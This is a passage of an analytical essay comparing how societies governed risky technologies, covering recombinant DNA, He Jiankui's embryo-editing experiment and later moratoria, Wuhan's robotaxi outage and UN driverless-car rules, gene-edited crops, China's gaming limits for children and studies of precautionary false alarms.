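Most of the people at Asilomar were biologists, and many wanted to do the experiments they were discussing. Senator Edward Kennedy praised them for thinking about the consequences of their work but complained that they were making public policy "in private". The organisers had also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Berg later said they did this deliberately, partly because time was short and partly because such uses seemed remote.

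The narrow agenda made agreement easier, because biologists could estimate the chance of an escape but had no special authority on whether parents should choose their children's genes. It also left later scientists with no agreed way to answer that question.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, did involve the public. In July 1976 its city council asked Harvard and MIT to stop their riskier experiments, then appointed a panel of residents to study them. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The residents also focused on safety, so their verdict shows only that ordinary people can judge a technical risk without demanding a ban.

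### The conditions of 2015 and 2017

In April 2015 scientists in Guangzhou published the first attempt to edit human embryos, using ones that could not have developed into babies. They found off-target changes and mosaic embryos. That December the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, chaired it.

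The organisers' closing statement allowed laboratory research on embryos but called any clinical use "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The consensus had to be about a particular use, so agreement on preventing a fatal disease would not extend to making children taller. The organisers did not specify which society had to agree, or how anyone would know that it had. Ten years later, the *Statement on Superintelligence* set a similar pair of conditions for AI.

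In February 2017 the US National Academies published *Human Genome Editing*, a report by a committee of scientists, lawyers and ethicists. It concluded that trials of heritable editing might be permissible after much more research, if they met a long list of criteria. They had to, for example, prevent a serious disease for which parents had no reasonable alternative, and introduce only gene variants already common and harmless in the population. The committee asked for continued reassessment with broad public participation, rather than a prior consensus.

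Opponents of heritable editing read this as a retreat from requiring consensus, because a government can consult the public and then ignore it. Defenders could reply that the criteria were strict, and that a society may never reach consensus on any question about reproduction. Both readings are fair, because the committee tightened the medical requirements for approval while loosening the political ones. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, believed he had met the committee's criteria.

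### He Jiankui's experiment

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | He Jiankui begins to assemble a team |
| March 2017 | The team starts recruiting couples, using a forged ethics approval |
| April 2018 | He Jiankui tells scientists in the United States that a woman is pregnant |
| October 2018 | Twin girls are born |
| 25 November 2018 | *MIT Technology Review* and the Associated Press reveal the project |
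| 28 November 2018 | He Jiankui defends it at the second international summit, in Hong Kong |
| 29 November 2018 | The Chinese government orders the work to stop |
| 2019 | A third child is born to another couple |
| 30 December 2019 | A Shenzhen court convicts He Jiankui and two colleagues |
| 1 March 2021 | A new criminal offence takes effect in China |

The team recruited eight couples in which only the man had HIV, and one couple withdrew. Chinese rules barred men with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had other men take the blood tests, according to investigators in Guangdong province. The couples received free treatment, and the consent form described the work as an AIDS vaccine project.

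The team aimed Cas9 at *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. People who inherit two copies of a version that lacks 32 DNA letters are highly resistant to HIV. Neither twin received that version. One girl had previously unstudied changes in both copies of the gene. The other kept a normal copy, so she could probably still catch HIV. The parents also had a safer option, because clinics can wash sperm to keep the virus from reaching the mother or child. The experiment therefore failed at least two of the criteria in *Human Genome Editing*.

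Several scientists abroad knew what He Jiankui intended. Michael Deem of Rice University in Texas, who had supervised his doctorate, told the Associated Press that he was present when couples gave their consent, though his lawyers later denied that he had done research on people. Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut of Stanford tried to talk He Jiankui out of it. Stephen Quake, a former supervisor at Stanford, urged him to get ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. He replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more, but he remained an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies until that November. Stanford later cleared its three scientists of misconduct.

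None of the scientists who privately objected to the project is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities. They had some excuse, since scientists routinely keep one another's unpublished work confidential, He Jiankui said that he had approval, and there was no obvious office to call. But their objections did not protect anyone. A journalist exposed the project after finding its documents in a public register of clinical trials, where the team had posted them weeks after the births.

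The court convicted He Jiankui under an existing law against practising medicine without a licence, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Guidelines from 2003 already forbade researchers to implant edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

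### What the agreement did not stop

NASW's *Heritable consequences* quotes Baltimore calling the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community", and argues that nobody had explicitly drawn the ethical line that He Jiankui crossed. That argument is too generous to him, since the 2015 statement ruled out clinical use until both conditions were met, and no one could have thought they were. But nothing enforced the statement except scientists' respect for it. He Jiankui wanted to be first, and a consensus against acting lets whoever breaks it be first.

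| | Recombinant DNA | Edited embryos |
|---|---|---|
| First exposure | 1972 to 1973: laboratory staff | Early 2018: the first pregnancy |
| First credible warning | None: the danger remained hypothetical | April 2015: unintended changes in laboratory embryos |
| Acknowledgement | July 1974, as a possible danger | December 2015 |
| Correction | July 1974: voluntary pause | November 2018: China halted the work |
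| Detection lag | Not applicable | About minus 3 years |
| Response lag | Not applicable | 3 years 7 months |
| Verified correction | Not needed: no harm appeared | None for the children |

The warning about embryo editing came almost three years before anyone was exposed, which is the aim of a consensus-first approach. Nobody with the power to stop an experiment used that time to watch for one. Scientists abroad knew of the pregnancy for the last seven months of the response lag.

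Agreement did help once the experiment was exposed. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned it within a day, and the government halted it within four days. Reporters and officials did not have to wait for a debate about whether it was acceptable, because the academies had published their conditions three years earlier.

No one has publicly confirmed the birth of another edited child since 2019. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans for edited babies that year, but Russia's health ministry called such work premature and he is not known to have attempted a pregnancy. Scientific disapproval is only one possible reason for the lack of imitators. The prison sentence was probably a stronger deterrent, and few couples need the technique. Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* summarises a May 2025 talk by the legal scholar Henry Greely, who cited the lack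 of a good use, political resistance and little money to be made. Greely also allowed that someone might be working in secret, which weakens the absence of known births as evidence of restraint.

### The children's health

The twins are now eight and the third child is seven. He Jiankui, who left prison in 2022, says all three are healthy, but Foong notes that nobody has verified this. There is also no proof that the edits protect them from HIV, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

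In June 2019 a paper in *Nature Medicine* appeared to show that people with two copies of the natural *CCR5* variant were 21 per cent more likely to die before the age of 76. It was retracted that October because the result came from an error in the genetic data. Other research suggests that people without a working *CCR5* gene are more likely to fall seriously ill from West Nile virus. Neither finding is a good guide to the health of the three children, because their changes differ from the natural variant and they may also have unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA.

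In early 2022 two Chinese bioethicists, Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng, proposed a centre to monitor and care for the gene-edited children. Others feared that it would subject them to lifelong surveillance. Regular examinations could help doctors catch problems early, but the children never agreed to be in an experiment and have a strong claim to be left alone.

Even if the three children born from He Jiankui's experiment are all healthy, that would not establish that embryo editing is safe. Three healthy children out of three are consistent with a risk of serious harm as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so the experiment has provided almost no information about the risk.

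### The ten-year moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including two inventors of CRISPR methods, proposed in *Nature* that countries voluntarily ban heritable editing for a fixed period of perhaps five years. The academies instead set up an international commission, which judged in September 2020 that the technique was not yet safe or effective enough. *Strict new guidelines lay out a path to heritable human gene editing* (Saey, 2020) reported that the commission also drew up a plan for introducing heritable editing if society decided to accept it.

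On 27 May 2025, trade and professional bodies revived the idea of a moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that nobody can yet ensure that heritable editing is safe, that there is no compelling medical need for it, and that the world lacks both the regulation and the ethical consensus to proceed. The groups also asked governments to strengthen legal bans, and called for denying money and academic credit to researchers who went ahead without permission and restricting their access to equipment and materials.

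These measures address the weakness that He Jiankui exposed, though some would work better than others. Restricting the sale of editing tools would be difficult because they are cheap and thousands of laboratories use them legally. But anyone trying to create an edited baby would struggle to do so without an IVF clinic, so inspecting clinics and protecting embryologists who report suspicious requests would probably catch more offenders.

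The three organisations behind the call know the field well, but they also have an interest in the outcome. The alliance represents more than 400 companies and institutions, many of which develop somatic treatments, and all three worry that a scandal over edited babies would damage confidence in those treatments. This does not make their safety argument wrong, but they would lose little from a ban on heritable editing and could lose a great deal without one.

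The organisations reaffirmed their call for a ten-year moratorium in November 2025, after reports of companies planning to edit embryos. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* calls for safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates before anyone tries the technique in people. Rhesus monkeys take about four years to reach breeding age. A study that followed edited monkeys until their grandchildren were grown would take about 13 years, so even one begun on the day of the original call would finish after the moratorium ended.

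### Companies that want to edit embryos

Greely's judgement that there was little money in embryo editing soon looked doubtful. In October 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised $30 million. According to Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, its backers include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two other American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, had closed by early 2026 because of money problems and internal conflict.

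Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, argues that correcting a few cells in an embryo is far easier than treating an adult whose organs are already damaged. He is right about the biology, but an adult can agree to a risky treatment, and parents can usually avoid the disease by choosing another embryo. KQED reported that Harrington expects editing to cost perhaps $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle one day and has used sickle cell disease as an example. If both parents carry one copy of the sickle cell gene, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of not having the disease. With four embryos, the chance that all have it is about 0.4 per cent.

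According to the same KQED broadcast, Preventive's executives have said privately that they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease. Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until enough preclinical research had shown the technique to be safe. The value of that promise depends on who decides when the research is enough, as with an AI lab's promise to deploy only safe models.

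Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics and was once married to He Jiankui, started a new company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. At its launch, the company said it was focused solely on research, which it would conduct only in the United States and under independent ethical review. But Tie has also said she aims to offer a broad range of germline therapies. She points to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments, as a legal route, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing.

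The American ban is a clause in federal spending bills that Congress has to renew each year. It bars the FDA from considering any trial that would start with a deliberately modified embryo, but no federal law explicitly forbids editing embryos for research. If state laws allowed a clinic to avoid the FDA, the ban might not stop it, although a court could well disagree with Tie's reading.

### The arguments of 2026

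New laboratory results made the dispute more pressing in 2026. After Egli's group reported its base editing work that June, the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler used *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026) to call for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing.

Opponents of editing have kept to arguments about need and safety. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, want to wait at least ten years, and until society reaches a consensus. Hunt runs the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. The argument that editing is unnecessary is strongest for diseases caused by a single gene, because parents can usually avoid passing these on by choosing an unaffected embryo. Supporters also hope to lower the risk of common diseases such as diabetes by changing many genes at once. Selecting among a handful of embryos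 reduces that risk much less. In January 2025, *Nature* published mathematical models of this idea along with a reply, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), which judged the risks considerable and the benefits uncertain. Changing many genes would also create more chances for an unintended change, so editing against common diseases, which has the largest potential market, is the furthest from being safe.

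In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that heritable changes need not be permanent, and that new ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional case for a ban. If this worked, it would give embryo editing some of what Collingridge called corrigibility. Reversing the intended edit would limit how far a mistake could spread through later generations, but it would not repair an accidental deletion elsewhere in the genome or give back the years the first child had already spent ill.

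At a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026, the South African legal scholar Donrich Thaldar proposed treating heritable editing as part of the reproductive freedom that the country's constitution protects, Wits University reports. The state would then have to justify any restriction, whereas strong precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer. A government could probably justify restrictions today on safety grounds alone, but this would be harder if editing became reliable and the remaining objections concerned inequality or respect for disabled people.

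### Who could say that there is a consensus

By 2020, observers disagreed about whether a consensus existed. Dickenson et al. (2020), in *Challenging Heritable Human Genome Editing*, complained that the old consensus against heritable changes had collapsed and that scientists were now planning how to proceed. Two years later, Sheehy (2022), in *Did He Jiankui ‘Make People Better’?*, wrote that reports since the scandal had reinforced an international consensus that editing was premature. Both can be right, because people can agree that it is too early for heritable editing while disagreeing deeply about whether it should ever happen. The third international summit, in London in March 2023, called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time", a wording that people on both sides could accept.

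Opinion polls cannot settle the matter. In a 2018 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about seven in ten Americans favoured editing embryos to prevent an incurable or fatal disease, but few favoured it to increase intelligence. The majority was for one use in one country, and Greely doubts that many supporters understand that the change would pass to later generations. Scientists' public statements may understate support, since some who favour embryo editing reportedly keep quiet for fear of sharing He Jiankui's reputation.

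The 2019 proposal in *Nature* offered the clearest procedure. After an initial ban expired, a country that wanted to allow a particular use would announce this and consult other countries for about two years. It would have to justify the use publicly, and its government would judge whether its citizens broadly agreed. The proposal therefore specified who would decide, which the 2015 statement did not. Its weakness is that a couple can travel to whichever country allows the use first, and their descendants may spread the edited genes anywhere.

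Parliaments can take a position on embryo editing without consulting other countries. Japan's did so on 17 July 2026, when it passed a law to prevent gene-edited babies, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). The law bans implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal to produce a child, and penalizes offenders. しんぶん赤旗's *ゲノム編集 当事者参画を/参院委 白川氏が主張* (2026) reports that Shirakawa, a member of the upper house, called for the people most affected to take part in the process.

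Wider consultation in South Africa has been useful but slow. The national research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. A meeting in Pretoria opened a broader consultation but reached no decision. The objections probably stopped a few experts from appearing to settle the question for the whole country. But the council has not replaced the section, and lawyers still disagree about whether a law against reproductive cloning covers edited embryos.

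No international body has the authority to declare the 2015 condition met. The 2020 commission recommended a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a channel for reporting rogue experiments, but left individual countries to decide whether to proceed. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still asking for credible international oversight and enforceable rules, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). The organisations that proposed a moratorium in 2025, which would run out in May 2035, did not specify who should then decide whether to lift it.

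## Comparisons between countries and across technologies

Countries have different rules on embryo editing, but only three edited children are known, which is too few to show whose rules work best. Differences in rules are more informative when many people use a technology. If one country allows a product and another forbids it, researchers can compare the harms to early users in the first country with the benefits that people in the second missed.

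The classic example of a difference between countries is thalidomide, a sedative that West German pharmacies sold from October 1957. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA repeatedly refused to approve it because she found the safety evidence inadequate. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it from German pharmacies that November. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, including several thousand in West Germany and about 17 in the United States.

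The delay in approving thalidomide protected Americans because the drug was already in use elsewhere. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who withheld approval, had worried mainly about nerve damage, and the proof of birth defects came from countries where pregnant women were already taking the drug. If every government had at first refused to approve it, the birth defects would probably have been discovered in whichever country approved it first.

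Most comparisons are less clear than this one, because countries differ in much besides their rules. A country that records every minor collision looks more dangerous than one that records only those the police attend. Governments also choose their rules for reasons that can affect the result. A government eager to promote an industry may license it early and investigate it reluctantly, which would make early licensing look safer than it is.

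### Driverless cars in China and at the United Nations

Chinese cities license driverless taxis in steps, usually starting with tests that have a safety driver on board. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that Baidu has offered driverless rides in Wuhan since August 2022. The Chinese website FintecDaily reported that by mid-2026 Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, had driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without a human driver.

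Meanwhile, governments were negotiating common rules at a UN forum in Geneva. Canada's delegate said this work had begun about ten years earlier, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). François Guichard, secretary of the forum's working party on automated vehicles, defended settling the rules first. He pointed out that regulations for electric cars had also been ready before the cars reached the market, according to The Star's *UN* (2024).

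On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in the middle of Wuhan's roads, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that other vehicles ran into some of them and that some passengers were stuck for hours. The police reported no injuries. One passenger said he had called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to reports relayed by the news site Ifeng.

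| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Apollo Go cars stop across Wuhan |
| 1 April | Police blame a "system failure"; Apollo Go suspends service in the city |
| 29 April | Bloomberg reports a national freeze on new permits |
| Late June | Regulators finish a safety review of the whole industry |
| 21 July | Momenta, another Chinese company, announces a permit for tests in Shenzhen |
| Early August | Passengers can again book rides in three districts of Wuhan |

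The cause of the Apollo Go robotaxi failure in Wuhan is still not public. The city's transport officials promised on 2 April to publish their findings, but in September FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor the repairs. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected a fault in the software or in the cars' connection to central computers. Either could have triggered a "safe stop", which may not have been designed for large-scale failures.

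Stopping is sensible for one driverless car that cannot determine how to proceed, but it becomes a hazard when a hundred cars do it together. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on any given evening. If the faults are independent, about one car stops each evening and a tow truck can deal with it. If all the cars depend on one server that fails one evening in 1,000, the average is the same, but about once in three years every car in the city stops at once. A crash rate per mile does not distinguish between these two cases.

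In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) counted Wuhan as the second mass failure in under four months and blamed the cars' dependence on central systems. If San Francisco counts as the first credible warning, Apollo Go had more than three months to prepare before the Wuhan failure.

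### The permit freeze and what it changed

China suspended autonomous driving permits after a Baidu outage, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Bloomberg reported that companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. Bloomberg's information about the freeze came from unnamed people, and the ministries involved did not comment.

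The freeze was therefore milder than a ban. It stopped exposure from growing while officials looked for similar weaknesses elsewhere, and most passengers kept their service. But it also held back companies whose cars had not failed. It was at least the second such freeze, as officials had stopped issuing permits for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go threatened taxi drivers' jobs. Both episodes resemble the pattern Zhang describes in Chinese regulation, in which long tolerance is followed by sudden restriction.

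The restart was also gradual. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report, reports that some cities had begun issuing permits again by late July. The clearest public evidence is the Shenzhen permit described in Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). According to 王, Apollo Go's service had returned to normal in Chongqing, Chengdu and some other cities by late June, but was still unavailable in Nanjing and Hefei.

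Later rules address some of what went wrong in Wuhan. On 30 July China published its first mandatory national safety standard for highly automated cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. In the same commentary, Wang Tiemei (王) explains that under the June draft a car may receive help from remote staff but must not depend on it to drive, and must bring itself to a safe stop if the connection fails. The published standard also requires a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

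Shanghai went further in October, requiring companies to send staff to a stranded test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). That would help a passenger in one broken-down car, but a company with a hundred stranded cars would need a hundred crews or a way to restart the cars remotely.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service within a day, but the national standard will not be binding until 15 months after the failure. Outsiders do not know what was broken, so they cannot verify that either step corrected it.

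### What ten years of negotiation produced

The UN forum adopted its rules on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must present a safety case, let auditors examine how they manage safety, and keep monitoring their cars in use. The cars must record safety data and drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

The forum passed the same rules twice, once under a 1958 treaty and once under a 1998 treaty. Countries in the 1958 treaty will accept cars that another member has approved. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, under which each country decides how to apply the rules. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that Guichard expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

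The governments agreed partly by not settling how safe a car has to be, which was the hardest question. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, notes that the draft sets no numerical thresholds. A manufacturer must show that no "unreasonable risk" remains, and national authorities will judge what is unreasonable. Leaving out a threshold is defensible, because Kalra and Paddock showed that nobody could prove a low death rate before release. But countries may apply the same words very differently.

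The UN's text also seems to have missed the danger, seen in Wuhan, of a failure that affects a whole fleet. Ten years of discussion had produced careful requirements for testing individual cars, but this problem emerged quickly in real use. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for such failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The next month China, the EU, the United States and four other countries asked for a mandate to amend the rules, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

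Regulators therefore learned something from China's early permits, though less than they could have. A rival company can't check its cars for a fault that Baidu has not described. The UN's monitoring rules would help, because they require manufacturers to investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities, though not necessarily to the public.

Each approach also drew on the other. China's delegate said in January that her country's national standard built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions. Countries that waited for the UN rules could meanwhile observe what happened on Chinese and American streets, much as the FDA benefited from Germany's experience with thalidomide. Negotiation alone therefore should not get the credit for any harms those countries avoided.

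### What waiting for safer cars might cost

Delaying driverless cars does harm, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to measure this harm in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared American road deaths under a policy of allowing driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with deaths under policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They repeated the comparison under many combinations of assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve.

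Early release saved more lives in the short term in nearly all the scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. The difference was sometimes more than half a million lives over several decades.

Such a large number comes mainly from reaching the later stage of deployment sooner, when driverless cars are safer and more widely used. If 40,000 people a year die on the roads, driverless cars that cover 2 per cent of all miles and are 10 per cent safer save 80 lives a year. Once they cover half of all miles and are 90 per cent safer, they save 18,000 a year. The first few years of an early release therefore save very few people directly, but bringing the later stage forward by five years saves about 90,000.

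The argument therefore depends mostly on whether early use speeds up improvement and adoption. It may well, since Waymo's cars encountered situations around school buses and in construction zones that its tests had not anticipated. But a bad early release could also slow adoption. Uber and Cruise abandoned their programmes after serious crashes, and one company's failure in Wuhan held up permits across China. A scandal that delayed widespread use by five years would eliminate the gain in the example.

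Kalra and Groves also assume that the cars' safety is known. If a car that seemed 10 per cent safer turned out to be 10 per cent more dangerous, the regulator would have to discover the mistake and act on it before the car came into wide use.

The same arithmetic suggests that China's freeze led to few deaths. Suppose that it and the local suspensions kept 3,000 cars off the road for four months, and that each would have driven as far as a Waymo does. Together they would have driven about 50 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in less than one death at American rates, and about three at five times those rates. A short pause leads to few deaths while a fleet is small, but it would lead to far more if driverless cars were already replacing half of all human driving. By then, however, a faulty update could also do much more damage.

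### Gene-edited crops in Europe and elsewhere

Plant breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and EU law exempts the resulting plants from its rules on genetically modified organisms. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer methods such as CRISPR are not exempt, because those methods lack a long safety record. A wheat plant with one edited DNA letter therefore needed the same authorisation as a plant carrying a gene from a bacterium, although it would have needed none if radiation had changed the same letter.

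Other countries had already chosen to regulate gene-edited crops differently. In 2015 Argentina began assessing them case by case, and it generally treats an edited plant as conventional if it contains no new combination of genetic material. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture told a scientist in Pennsylvania that a mushroom he had edited to resist browning did not need its approval. An American company began selling oil from gene-edited soybeans in 2019, and a Japanese company began selling a tomato edited to contain more of the amino acid GABA in 2021.

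Nobody has linked these gene-edited foods to a confirmed illness or to environmental damage. This is somewhat reassuring, especially since many of the edits resemble natural mutations. But the foods have sold in small quantities, and in the United States and Argentina they carry no special label that would help doctors or researchers identify who has eaten them. A mild or slow harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

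The case closest to a warning involved bulls that the American company Recombinetics had edited so that they would not grow horns. The company reported that it had found no unintended changes. In 2019, FDA scientists examined the published genetic data and found that one bull also carried bacterial DNA left over from the editing process, including genes for antibiotic resistance. The company had not looked for it. There was no evidence that the extra DNA had harmed the animal, but the error shows why it is risky to let developers decide alone that an edit has caused no unintended changes. Checking for leftover DNA is much cheaper than the full European procedure.

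The harm from Europe's delay is harder to establish. After the ruling, some seed companies told their European trade association that they had stopped or reduced their research on gene editing, but they wanted the law changed and so had a reason to emphasise the damage. The evidence from Argentina is somewhat better. Agustina Whelan and colleagues, who worked on the country's regulation, reported in 2020 that small firms and public institutions made up a much larger share of developers for gene-edited products than for older genetically modified ones, which multinationals dominated. This difference is consistent with expensive approvals keeping small developers out, but gene editing is also a cheaper technique.

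Estimates in lives exist only for the older technology, genetic modification. In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because of delays to Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to supply vitamin A. They assumed that the rice could have been in use by 2002. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover replied in 2016 that the rice was not ready, because its early versions yielded less than ordinary varieties. Their objection applies to many estimates of the harm from delay, because it is easy to overlook the faults of a product that never reached farmers.

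The EU has since moved towards the Argentine position. In April 2021 the European Commission concluded that the existing law did not suit the new techniques, and in July 2023 it proposed a replacement. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025. Plants whose changes could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding would mostly be exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms, although their seeds would carry a label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides and plants with more complex changes would stay under the stricter rules.

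Under the agreement, the rules would apply two years after entering into force, so breeders could not use the easier route before 2028. That is seven years after the Commission accepted that the law was unsuitable, about as long as Tesla took to correct Autopilot. The original restriction now looks unnecessary for simple edits, though the evidence is too thin to be sure. A government that restricts a technology by mistake also takes time to correct the mistake, and the people harmed in the meantime are harder to identify than the victims of a crash.

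### China's time limits for children

Before Australia restricted children's access to social media accounts, China had tried to limit how long children could play games and watch videos. In November 2019 its publishing regulator restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. On 30 August 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Games companies had to check players' real names and ages.

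Video apps faced similar pressure. In September 2021 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them at night. In August 2023 China's internet regulator proposed a "minor mode" for phones and apps, with suggested limits ranging from 40 minutes a day for children under 8 to two hours for those aged 16 and 17.

David Zendle and colleagues tested China's 2019 limit in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. They used records from Unity, a company whose software runs many games, covering more than 7 billion hours of play on over 2 billion Chinese accounts. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the limit took effect as before. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling or halving as meaningful, so they concluded that heavy play had not meaningfully changed. A further analysis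 of the 2021 rules gave a similar result.

The study is very large, but its records cover only part of the industry and do not include players' ages. If under-18s made up a fifth of heavy players and the law had ended all their heavy play, the total would have fallen by only 20 per cent, far short of half, and a rise among adults could have hidden the fall. The result counts against a large effect on gaming as a whole, but it cannot rule out a substantial one on children.

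Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2020 and 0.7 per cent in September 2021, the first month of the stricter limit. The fall is too large to be a coincidence. But Tencent can count only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so a child who plays on a grandparent's account is counted as an adult. The truth probably lies between the two findings, with some children playing less and others using someone else's account.

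South Korea had a rule similar to China's, which from 2011 barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Korean researchers found that it had at most small effects on sleep and internet use, partly because children could use a parent's details or switch to games on their phones. On 25 August 2021, five days before China announced its tighter one-hour limit, the Korean government said it would abolish the rule.

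The Chinese figures measure time rather than health, so they cannot show whether the limits corrected a harm. The government could have learned much more by introducing the limits in randomly chosen provinces a few months apart, but it would have had to accept that the rule might not work.

### Late lessons and false alarms

The broadest comparison across technologies is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. The agency asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came, what authorities did or failed to do about it, and what costs and benefits followed. The second volume adds newer cases such as leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT.

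| | Asbestos in Britain | CFCs and the ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| First exposure | About 1879, when large-scale mining began | About 1930 |
| First credible warning | 1898: a factory inspector reports damage to workers' health | 1974: two chemists predict ozone loss |
| Acknowledgement | 1931: rules on asbestos dust | 1985: international convention |
| Correction | 1999: ban on remaining uses | 1987: treaty to cut production |
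| Detection lag | About 19 years | About 44 years |
| Response lag | 101 years | 13 years |
| Verified correction | In part: deaths from the related cancer mesothelioma have begun to fall | Yes: CFC levels in the air are falling |

The two response lags differ so much partly because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas asbestos was built into ships, schools and houses. Asbestos diseases also take decades to appear, so people were still dying from exposure that had ended long before the ban.

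These histories show that authorities have often ignored good warnings for a long time. They can't show how often warnings are right, because the agency chose hazards already known to be serious. If only 50 of 1,000 alarms raised by scientists in the last century had been justified, a book about some of those 50 would read the same.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner addressed this problem in the second volume, building on a 2007 study by Hansen, Tickner and a colleague. They searched the literature for cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms and interviewed experts on regulation, which gave them 88 cases. They then checked whether regulators had acted on each alarm and whether later evidence had ruled out the suspected hazard.

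Only four cases passed. Two were the sweetener saccharin, which caused tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not operate in people, and the irradiation of food to kill germs. The third was the fear that a disease that had ruined much of the American maize crop in 1970 would return the next year. The fourth was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, which vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

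Hansen and Tickner counted four of the 88 cases as false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or regulators had never imposed a restriction. They also left out cases that scientists were still debating. Leaving these out is reasonable when the evidence is uncertain, but it favours precaution. If 20 of the 88 cases were unresolved and half of those eventually proved harmless, the count of false alarms would rise from four to 14.

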